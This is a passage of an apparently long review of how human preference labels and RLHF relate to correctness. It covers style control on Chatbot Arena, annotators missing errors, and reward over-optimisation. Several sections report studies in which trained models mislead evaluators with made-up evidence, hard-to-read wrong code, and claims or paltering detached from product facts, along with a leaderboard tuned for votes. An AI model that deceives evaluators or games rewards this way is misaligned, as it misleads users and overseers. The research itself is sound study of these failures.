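The experiment measured the outcome by votes on Chatbot Arena, so it found that agreement with votes predicts votes, which doesn't establish that preference is the better training target. If the researchers had counted correct answers instead, the order might have been different. When they adjusted the final votes for style, the link with preference accuracy weakened slightly and the link with correctness didn't change, so part of preference's advantage may have come from predicting which style people like. The experiment also used only nine reward models, one base model and one training method, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

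PPE can't be used to measure how often voters choose the right answer either, because the votes and the verified answers come from different prompts. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the right answer in each pair is known. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one subtly wrong, so style reveals little about which is correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues argue that a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. They say that people under time pressure get this order wrong on hard questions and favour whichever answer looks more plausible.

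Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark to test language models as judges, so its scores don't measure how often people fail to pick the correct answer. In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. By February 2026, a reward model trained by Wang, Liu and colleagues had reached 82% (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 2026).

Recognising correct answers and predicting preferences are partly separate skills. The best model judge that Zhao and colleagues tried, o3, matched researchers' votes on SciArena 65% of the time, well below the 82% agreement between two experts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained two versions of a small reward model that writes out its reasons before choosing. One considered many criteria side by side, such as accuracy and clarity, and the other first solved the problem itself, then used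 its solution to judge the answers. Both were compared with an ordinary reward model after the first stage of training. The version with many criteria was 1.1 points better at predicting preferences and 2.0 points worse at recognising correct answers. The version that solved the problem first was 2.3 points worse on preferences and 0.6 points better on correctness.

The trade-off disappeared after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The version that solved the problem first then scored higher than an ordinary model with the same training, by 2.1 points on preferences and 1.3 on correctness. These differences are small and come from a small model, not from people, but they give some reason to think that a judge can get better at checking answers without getting worse at predicting what people like.

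### Help that people like and help that works

A correct answer may not help someone, and a flawed one sometimes does, so finding out whether people prefer what helps them requires measuring how well they do at a task. *RealHumanEval* (Mozannar et al., 2024) did this for programming. In the study, 243 people worked on coding tasks with help from one of seven language models, either through a chat window or through automatic suggestions as they typed. The models ranged in strength from CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, both now dated, to GPT-4o.

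Models that scored higher on standard coding tests generally made programmers more productive, although a large gain in test scores could bring a much smaller gain in productivity. Programmers' preferences, inferred from behaviour such as how often they accepted a suggestion, did not correlate with their performance. A developer who wanted to speed up programmers would have learned more from the test scores than from the programmers' apparent preferences.

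The result suggests that an immediate reaction to help can be a poor guide to what the help achieves. It doesn't prove that side-by-side preference labels would do as badly, because accepting a suggestion isn't quite the same as choosing between two answers. A programmer may accept a suggestion as a convenient starting point and then rewrite most of it, and she has no second suggestion to compare it with.

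The gap between what people prefer and what helps them can be wider when the benefit comes later. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed to protect learning, and some without either. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48%, but when pupils later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

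The pupils who used the ordinary version didn't notice that they had learned less. Bastani and colleagues didn't ask them to choose between answers, so the experiment contains no preference labels. But suppose one of these pupils had compared a full solution with a hint while she was stuck on a problem. The full solution would have helped her finish it, and she couldn't have known how she would do without help in the exam at the end of the session. If she had preferred the full solution, her label might have been accurate about what helped her at that moment and still have led a developer towards the version that taught her less.

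More expertise or more time to read the two answers wouldn't fully solve this problem. An experienced teacher might predict that the hint will help the pupil learn more, but someone would have to wait for the exam to find out whether she was right.

### When preference tracks truth

Suppose one answer is right and the other is wrong. An annotator notices the error with probability *d*, and if she notices it she always picks the right answer. If she doesn't, she chooses on other grounds, such as which answer is easier to read, and picks the right one with probability *q*. Then

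P(she picks the right answer) = d + (1 − d) × q

The programmers in the ChatGPT study missed 39% of wrong answers, so we can set *d*, the chance that a rater spots the error, to 0.61. If the two answers are otherwise equally appealing, *q*, her chance of picking the correct answer when she misses the error, is 0.5, and she picks correctly about 80% of the time overall. If the wrong answer is more attractive and *q* is 0.3, she still picks correctly 73% of the time. If the error is subtle and *d* falls to 0.2, those figures drop to 60% and 44%. When raters are right less than half the time, collecting more labels of the same kind makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as Condorcet's theorem implies.

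Preference therefore tracks truth well when annotators usually notice errors, or when wrong answers have no other advantage. A developer can do most about the first. An annotator is more likely to notice an error if:

- she can check the answer cheaply, as with a sum or a program that crashes when it runs
- she has enough time to do the check, and does it
- she knows the subject well enough to recognise a false claim or know where to look it up
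- the error shows in the answer itself, as a contradiction does, and doesn't depend on a fact that the answer leaves out.

The evidence for this list is indirect, because none of the studies above varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. SciArena's researchers seem more reliable than the programmers, but they also voted on different questions, and Zhao and colleagues used a more lenient standard. Among the programmers, familiarity had no clear link to missed errors, which is a reason not to rely on expertise alone, since an expert who skims two answers may do worse than a careful beginner who runs the code.

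On this account, preference labels should be least reliable on questions like whether two medicines are safe to take together, where a false answer can be fluent and consistent, with nothing in the text to show that it's wrong. Even a pharmacist might miss an error if she relied on memory instead of looking it up.

Even a correct choice doesn't prove that the annotator checked. Wang and colleagues describe a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters. Human experts preferred the answer that kept to the limit. The model o3-mini chose the same answer, but partly because the answer used emoji and had a heading claiming that the advertisements were under 100 characters. The model gave no sign of having counted the characters. A human annotator could easily do the same, and her label would look identical to that of someone who had counted. But a wrong answer with the same heading would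 mislead her.

One remedy is to ask annotators for their reasons. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made people evaluate answers more carefully and made their labels more reliable. The developer can also check the reasons. For example, if an annotator writes that an answer exceeds the character limit, anyone can count the characters.

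## How much do length, formatting and confidence decide?

An annotator who misses an error has to choose between the answers on other grounds. The easiest to see are presentation features, which are measurable properties of how an answer looks and sounds, such as length, bold text, lists, tone and the number of citations. Annotators tend to pick longer answers with more bold text and more citations, and they notice fewer factual errors in answers that sound confident. But good answers also tend to be fuller and better organised, so it's harder to say how often presentation decides the choice.

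### How style control works

Researchers usually measure the influence of presentation with *style control*. LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, popularized the method in its post *Does style matter* (2024). The group wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high on the site while Claude, which many people found better in use, ranked so low.

Chatbot Arena already ranked models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a single strength instead of scoring each answer. Style control adds a term for each presentation feature. With one feature, the formula becomes

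log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ × (A's feature − B's feature)

where s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models and γ is the coefficient for the feature. A regression finds the strengths and coefficients that best fit the votes. Because every model has its own strength, a strong model that always writes at length doesn't by itself make length look valuable. The coefficient depends on whether models do better than usual when their answers are longer than usual, compared with their opponents'.

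LMSYS measured length differences as a share of the two answers' combined length. Twenty extra tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word) therefore count for much more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520. The group then rescaled each feature so that its coefficient refers to a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary.

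The coefficient for length was 0.249, so a difference of this size went with about 28% higher odds of winning. If two models were equally strong, the one with the longer response would win 56% of the time instead of 50%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

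### Why a coefficient isn't a cause

Suppose a model answers some mathematics questions with full working and others with only a final number. The working makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right. If voters choose the longer answers because they are right, length will still have a positive coefficient in the regression. Controlling for which model wrote an answer doesn't fix this, because the same model wrote both kinds. LMSYS gave written-out reasoning as an example of this kind of hidden influence.

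A feature's coefficient can also reflect other features that tend to occur with it. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A coefficient therefore doesn't predict the effect of putting a few phrases of a finished answer in bold.

### What 137,000 French votes show

The most detailed recent study is *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, a French government website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. The study measured only the text that voters could see when voting, and estimated how each feature related to the odds of winning. The table gives the change in odds for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature, holding the models' identities fixed.

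| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. The smaller sample doesn't explain the fall for bold text, because the estimate on those same votes was 20.4% with formatting features alone. About half of bold text's apparent advantage was therefore shared with length and language. The estimate for lists fell to nearly zero and was no longer statistically significant.

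An 11% increase in the odds makes little difference to any one vote, raising a 50% chance of winning to 53%, but such differences can add up across thousands of votes. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rose 43.

In the full analysis, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the vote followed a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds after a longer exchange. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text may help readers find the main points, and that it adds less once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

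Zilinskas and colleagues found that removing the influence of style did not bring the ranking closer to seven outside measures of ability. It should have done so if style simply hid the models' real abilities. The broadest measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the 38 models that appeared in both, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index, where 1 would mean the same order. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language too lowered it to 0.635.

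These falls could be due to chance, so they don't prove that adjustment made the ranking worse. The comparison also left out some of the models that moved furthest. On the site's live ranking in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. The index had no matching entry for GPT-5.3, so it couldn't test whether this move was a correction, as it would seem to anyone who expected the model to do well. Even with an entry, a benchmark that marks final answers wouldn't register an improvement in clarity.

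### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations look like evidence, but a reader has to open the source to find out whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models that can search the web, over seven weeks in spring 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win.

To test whether it mattered if the cited pages supported the claims, the researchers had a language model split each answer in about 800 conversations into claims. The model then compared each claim with the web page cited for it, and marked the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of supporting citations was associated with about 33% higher odds of winning the vote (coefficient 0.285). The same increase in irrelevant citations was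 associated with about 31% higher odds (coefficient 0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That is plausible, because many of the irrelevant citations were about a related subject or a slightly different claim, and a voter would struggle to notice the mismatch without reading the page. But an answer with more cited claims may also cover more of the question. If voters liked the broader coverage, the coefficients for both kinds of citation could be positive even if they ignored the citations. The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational, and it also depends on a language model's grading of the sources.

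The researchers who voted on SciArena seem to have been more careful about citations, perhaps because they knew the literature and had more reason to care whether the cited papers supported the answer.

Search Arena's voters slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia, so they didn't reward every sign of authority either. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. In one case, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. Voters may have been judging which source could answer the question rather than favouring one kind of source.

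### Confidence and the errors people notice

Confident wording could affect a vote differently from bold text, by making the annotator less likely to notice an error. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on models that are now long out of date. Each model received a hidden instruction to write either as an authority on the subject or as someone cautious and unfamiliar with it. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the answers and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

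| How the model was told to write | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request. As the wording became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only 57% of the errors in the cautious answers and 9% of those in the assertive ones. An annotator who guesses after missing an error will pick the right answer just under 80% of the time if they catch 57% of errors, and about 55% of the time if they catch 9%.

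The experiment didn't hold the content fixed, because the models wrote a new answer under each instruction. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot. The researchers who supplied the more careful judgements also knew what they were testing. Still, these factors would have to have large effects to explain such a wide gap.

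In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and another group rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors, and misrepresentations of what the user had written, lowered them much less. Hosking and colleagues concluded that preference scores under-represent factuality. But the analysis relied on crowdworkers to mark the errors, and the later experiment suggests that they missed most of the factual ones. Factual errors may therefore have seemed to matter less partly because people overlooked them, and not only because people noticed and forgave them.

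Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, compared how people and language models respond to errors of different severity. They took about 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers on 29 properties. From these ratings, they estimated how often an answer would win if it was better on one property and otherwise equal. When people chose, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning, while one with fewer moderate errors had only a 52% chance. Fewer minor errors made no clear difference, at 49%. When GPT-4-Turbo chose, the figures were 76%, 58% and 50%.

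GPT-4-Turbo had an advantage in this comparison because it had also decided what counted as an error. If it missed a mistake that a human voter caught, the voter could seem indifferent to errors. Four of the researchers checked the errors it had found and agreed with 85% of them. The results also don't show that model judges can safely replace people. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that these judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

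Li and colleagues also found that people clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits, especially when the request was unsafe or conversational. Training on these preferences could push a model towards false confidence, since people would choose a convincing guess over "I don't know". But answers that admit limits are often less helpful too. When Hosking and colleagues asked a model told to be cautious how to make sloe gin, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Someone could prefer a real recipe to that answer without objecting to its honesty.

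### Bias, or part of a good answer?

Some researchers treat the influence of style as a bias to remove, while others think style control may remove part of what makes an answer good. The case for calling it a bias is strongest when a feature suggests a quality the answer lacks. A citation suggests that someone could check the claim, and confident wording suggests that the writer knows the subject. A reader who trusts these signals is worse off if the cited page is irrelevant or the claim is false.

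Length and layout are harder to dismiss, because a longer answer may include an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and headings help a reader find it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average, although the studies used teaching materials rather than competing answers.

The voting data also suggest that people don't reward length for its own sake. In Compar:IA votes on shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6% in votes on longer answers. On Search Arena, the coefficient for length was less than half as large for factual lookups as for all questions together. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive. These results are roughly what we'd expect if people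 wanted a complete answer and cared little about length beyond that.

The same feature can be useful in one answer and harmful in another. In an answer about boiling an egg, putting the time for a soft yolk in bold helps the reader find it faster, which is useful only if the time is correct. A regression on votes combines both cases into one coefficient, so a developer can't tell from a positive coefficient whether to remove the feature's influence. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see how sensitive a model's position is to presentation. They also warn that a ranking that rewards visible formatting could encourage developers to tune their models for it.

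The right adjustment also depends on what the developer wants to measure. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that the same feature may raise ratings from both people and language models, so removing its influence from a model judge could make the judge agree with people less. Lower agreement is a problem if the judge is supposed to predict human preferences, but it may be worth accepting if the developer wants to know which answer is correct.

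### The same content in a different form

Researchers could separate the effect of form from that of content by writing a plain version and a formatted version of one answer, with the same claims, and randomly choosing which to show against a fixed competitor. Any difference in votes would then come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in September 2026.

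Such an experiment would show whether formatting changes votes, but not whether it does so for a good reason. To test that, the researchers would also need versions with a known error. Formatting would be part of an answer's quality if it helped people choose the correct answer, and a bias if it helped the wrong answer win just as often. The researchers could also test readers on the content afterwards to find out whether formatting had helped them understand it.

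*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether people prefer texts with more of the words that training on human feedback seems to promote. Across 4,038 choices between variants of a text, people preferred the variant with more of these words 52.4% of the time. The effect is statistically clear but very small. It reversed for texts containing the word "nuanced", where people chose the variant with more of these words only 46.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that readers had started to notice the word and dislike it.

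Larger changes of wording can have larger effects. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026), people compared scientific texts with paraphrases by a language model told to improve them. They moderately favoured the paraphrases for clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. *LLM or Human* (2026) asked people to choose among research abstracts. About 45% chose one written by a person and edited by a language model, compared with 27–28% each for abstracts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. That preference came mainly from participants who had information about authorship, so it may partly reflect their views about how people should use language models.

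These experiments used scientific prose, and an edit can change a claim as well as its wording. Li and colleagues tried to change the style of chat answers by instructing models to show the three properties that people liked most or least for each kind of request. Two of the researchers compared the answers to 80 requests with unmodified answers from GPT-4-Turbo. Adding the popular properties left GPT-4-Turbo's win rate at 50%, so they gave this already strong model no measurable advantage with these two judges. Adding the unpopular ones cut its win rate to 35%, but the instructions could have changed the content of the answers as well as their style.

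## What happens when a model is trained to win preferences?

Training a model to win preferences usually makes people prefer its answers. It can also make the answers more accurate, or make wrong answers more convincing. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the model can write answers that are both correct and appealing, and whether annotators notice when an appealing answer is wrong.

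### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results are a fair guide to how well a school teaches until the school starts teaching only what's in the exam.

Preference training rewards a model for giving answers that annotators prefer. Among the answers a model ordinarily gives, those with higher rewards may well be better on average. But training favours the answers with the highest rewards, and an answer can score highly because it's correct or because it has other qualities that annotators like. If few answers are correct and many are appealing but incorrect, the highest scores will mostly go to the incorrect ones.

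A 2022 theorem by Skalse and others, described in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) and other recent work, shows that this is hard to avoid completely. The theorem compares a proxy reward with the true reward across every possible policy. Some change of policy will raise the proxy and lower the true reward, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or is constant and therefore useless. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change, or how much damage it would do.

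### Right and attractive at once

Suppose annotators like both correctness and confidence, and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly. An answer earns 1 point if it's correct and 1.5 points if it sounds confident. By the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators pick a correct answer over an equally confident wrong one 73% of the time. But they pick a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one 62% of the time.

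Now take a hard question. The starting policy gives a correct but hedged answer 40% of the time, a wrong and confident one 30% of the time, and a wrong and hedged one 30% of the time. The exponential formula from the first section gives these results as β, the optimisation strength, increases:

| β | Correct answers | Wrong and confident answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 0.85 |
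| 1 | 40% | 49% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 32% | 65% | 1.29 |
| 4 | 15% | 85% | 1.42 |

Before training, the reward was a reasonable guide, since correct answers scored 1 on average and wrong ones scored 0.75. Selection then removed the wrong answers that scored badly and kept those that scored well, so by β = 4 the average wrong answer scored 1.5. A developer who looked only at the mean reward would think training was going well throughout.

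Accuracy rises slightly at first, to about 41% near β = 0.5. Under the exponential formula, an answer gains share as β increases if its reward is above the current mean, and loses share if its reward is below it. The correct answers here have a reward of 1, so they gain share only until the mean reward reaches 1.

The same annotators can also make a model much more accurate. Suppose that on an easier question, 40% of the policy's initial answers are correct and hedged, 10% are correct and confident, 30% are wrong and hedged, and 20% are wrong and confident. Accuracy rises from 50% to 66% at β = 1 and 91% at β = 3. The reward is the same as before, but now some answers earn both the point for correctness and the 1.5 for confidence, and these come to make up most of the output as β increases.

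If just 1% of the starting answers to the hard question were correct and confident, and 39% correct and hedged, accuracy at β = 4 would be 67% instead of 15%. A developer could therefore raise accuracy a lot by making the model better at the subject before preference training, without changing any labels.

These examples treat each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. If a confident tone wins preferences on easy questions, where the model is usually right, the model might also sound confident on hard questions, where it is often wrong.

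### How hard can training push?

Real reward models also make mistakes about what annotators prefer, and strong optimisation can exploit those mistakes. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments the researchers wanted to run, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then optimised a policy against the proxy. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

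The pattern appeared with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, although reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence from the initial policy to produce the same effects. Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty may still help by keeping the policy from moving too far, but a developer could also do that by stopping training earlier.

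It isn't clear whether larger models make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones, but they tested only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites other experiments in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it still has the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall with methods of this kind. In their experiments, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

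More preference labels allow a harder push. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for how much. If M is the number of labels and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

While K is smaller than log M, moving the policy further improves the answers. Beyond that point, the labels don't contain enough information to support more improvement, and moving the policy further risks making the answers worse.

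Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule about labels. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. For each reward model, they found the best gold score that best-of-N could reach with N up to 8,192. The predicted curve accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these scores, and it still fitted well when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted about as well as one in √log M, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly. Under the √log M formula alone, going from 600 labels to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%.

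Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each further round helps less.

These experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they measure how far a reward model departs from the annotators it imitates but miss the annotators' own errors. More labels can bring the reward model closer to the annotators. In the hard question above, accuracy fell from 40% to 15% even though the reward model made no mistakes about annotators' preferences.

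### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training exploits human evaluators' mistakes. They used tasks with known right answers and measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right, before and after training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the passage and decide which answer was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct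 judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the original model or the trained one.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate runs. In one, the reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers to similar questions, and in the other, from ordinary votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They meant this reward to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

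| Task and source of the reward | False positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but the figures are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. The comparison used only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase didn't come from the trained model failing on harder questions. Evaluators' overall approval of the trained model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while its accuracy barely changed.

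The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58%. Evaluators caught the error in the original model's program at once but accepted the trained model's program. On QuALITY, the trained model more often argued consistently for a wrong answer and made up evidence that evaluators found convincing.

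Training the model on Chatbot Arena votes lowered *d*, the chance that an annotator notices an error, which the earlier formula for how often annotators pick the right answer treated as fixed. Evaluators noticed 30% of the model's wrong answers after training, down from 53% before. If a developer then collected new labels on the trained model's answers, even the same annotators would be less reliable than before.

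Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the right choice on QuALITY and programs that passed all the tests on APPS. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the misleading answers came from the imperfect rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself. But the explanations on QuALITY didn't become more convincing, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure even when the model was right.

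The time limit probably matters a lot. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. With an hour each, they might have caught far more errors. The programming result is weaker evidence about preferences because the reward came from two tests, not preference labels. The experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes is closest to how developers train chat models, but it tested a small model from 2023 on a single task.

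### Claims that stop following the facts

A model might give more wrong answers after training because it has lost information, or because it has learned to make claims that don't depend on the information it has. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart. The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech produced without regard for whether it's true.

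The researchers used a simulated shop in which a model helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The customer can see only prices, while the model also has the product records. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product's record listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or didn't mention it. They compared the small model Llama-3-8b with a version trained by RLHF for the customer's immediate satisfaction.

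| Product record | Model claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the record and the model's claim, measured by Cramér's V, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means the record fully determines the claim. Satisfaction rose sharply, and over 80% of the trained model's answers received the top rating.

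Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and recorded the probability they gave each option. Training changed these probabilities much less than it changed the claims. The trained model could still mostly tell a product with the feature from one without it, but it recommended both in similar terms.

The trained model also used more paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. After training, an answer with paltering was associated with nearly twice as large a loss to the customer as before. Checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't catch this, because every sentence could be true.

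The shop penalizes honesty unusually heavily because the customer can't check a claim before rating the conversation. An honest "no" earns a lower rating, while a false "yes" brings no immediate penalty. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by only 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop. The results also depend on a language model's classifications. The shop is therefore better evidence of what training can do when annotators can't see the facts than of how often chat models mislead people in ordinary use.

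### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Developers can also optimise for preferences by choosing which model to release. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *llama 4*. That score put it second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the experimental version wasn't the model Meta released to the public.

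LMArena, which runs the site, responded that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published over 2,000 of the version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its competitors', with frequent emoticons. According to AiNews, when LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

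Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is applying best-of-N to whole models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

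Part of the benefit is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena (formerly LMArena) replied, correctly, that these scores were within the expected margin of error, but a company that can choose to publish only the higher score still benefits from the error.

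The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated from simulations that private testing could add 50 or even 100 points, though they give inconsistent figures for how many variants this would take. Arena objected that the result depended on the researchers' assumption about how much variants differ. It calculated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It also said that any company could test variants privately, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes arrived.

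A model that scored well by luck will lose its advantage as new votes come in, but one that voters really prefer will keep it. Arena replied that any substantial gain must come from "substantial model improvements", which assumes that whatever wins votes is an improvement. If the experimental Maverick won because people liked its long, enthusiastic answers, it would have kept winning however many votes the site collected.

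Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on the site's data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model had judged ArenaHard, so the experiment didn't show a gain in human votes. The results do suggest that a model can get much better at the kind of prompt a leaderboard uses without learning more about the world.

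### When preference training makes models more truthful

Preference training has also made models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On tasks based on a text in the prompt, such as summarising it, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

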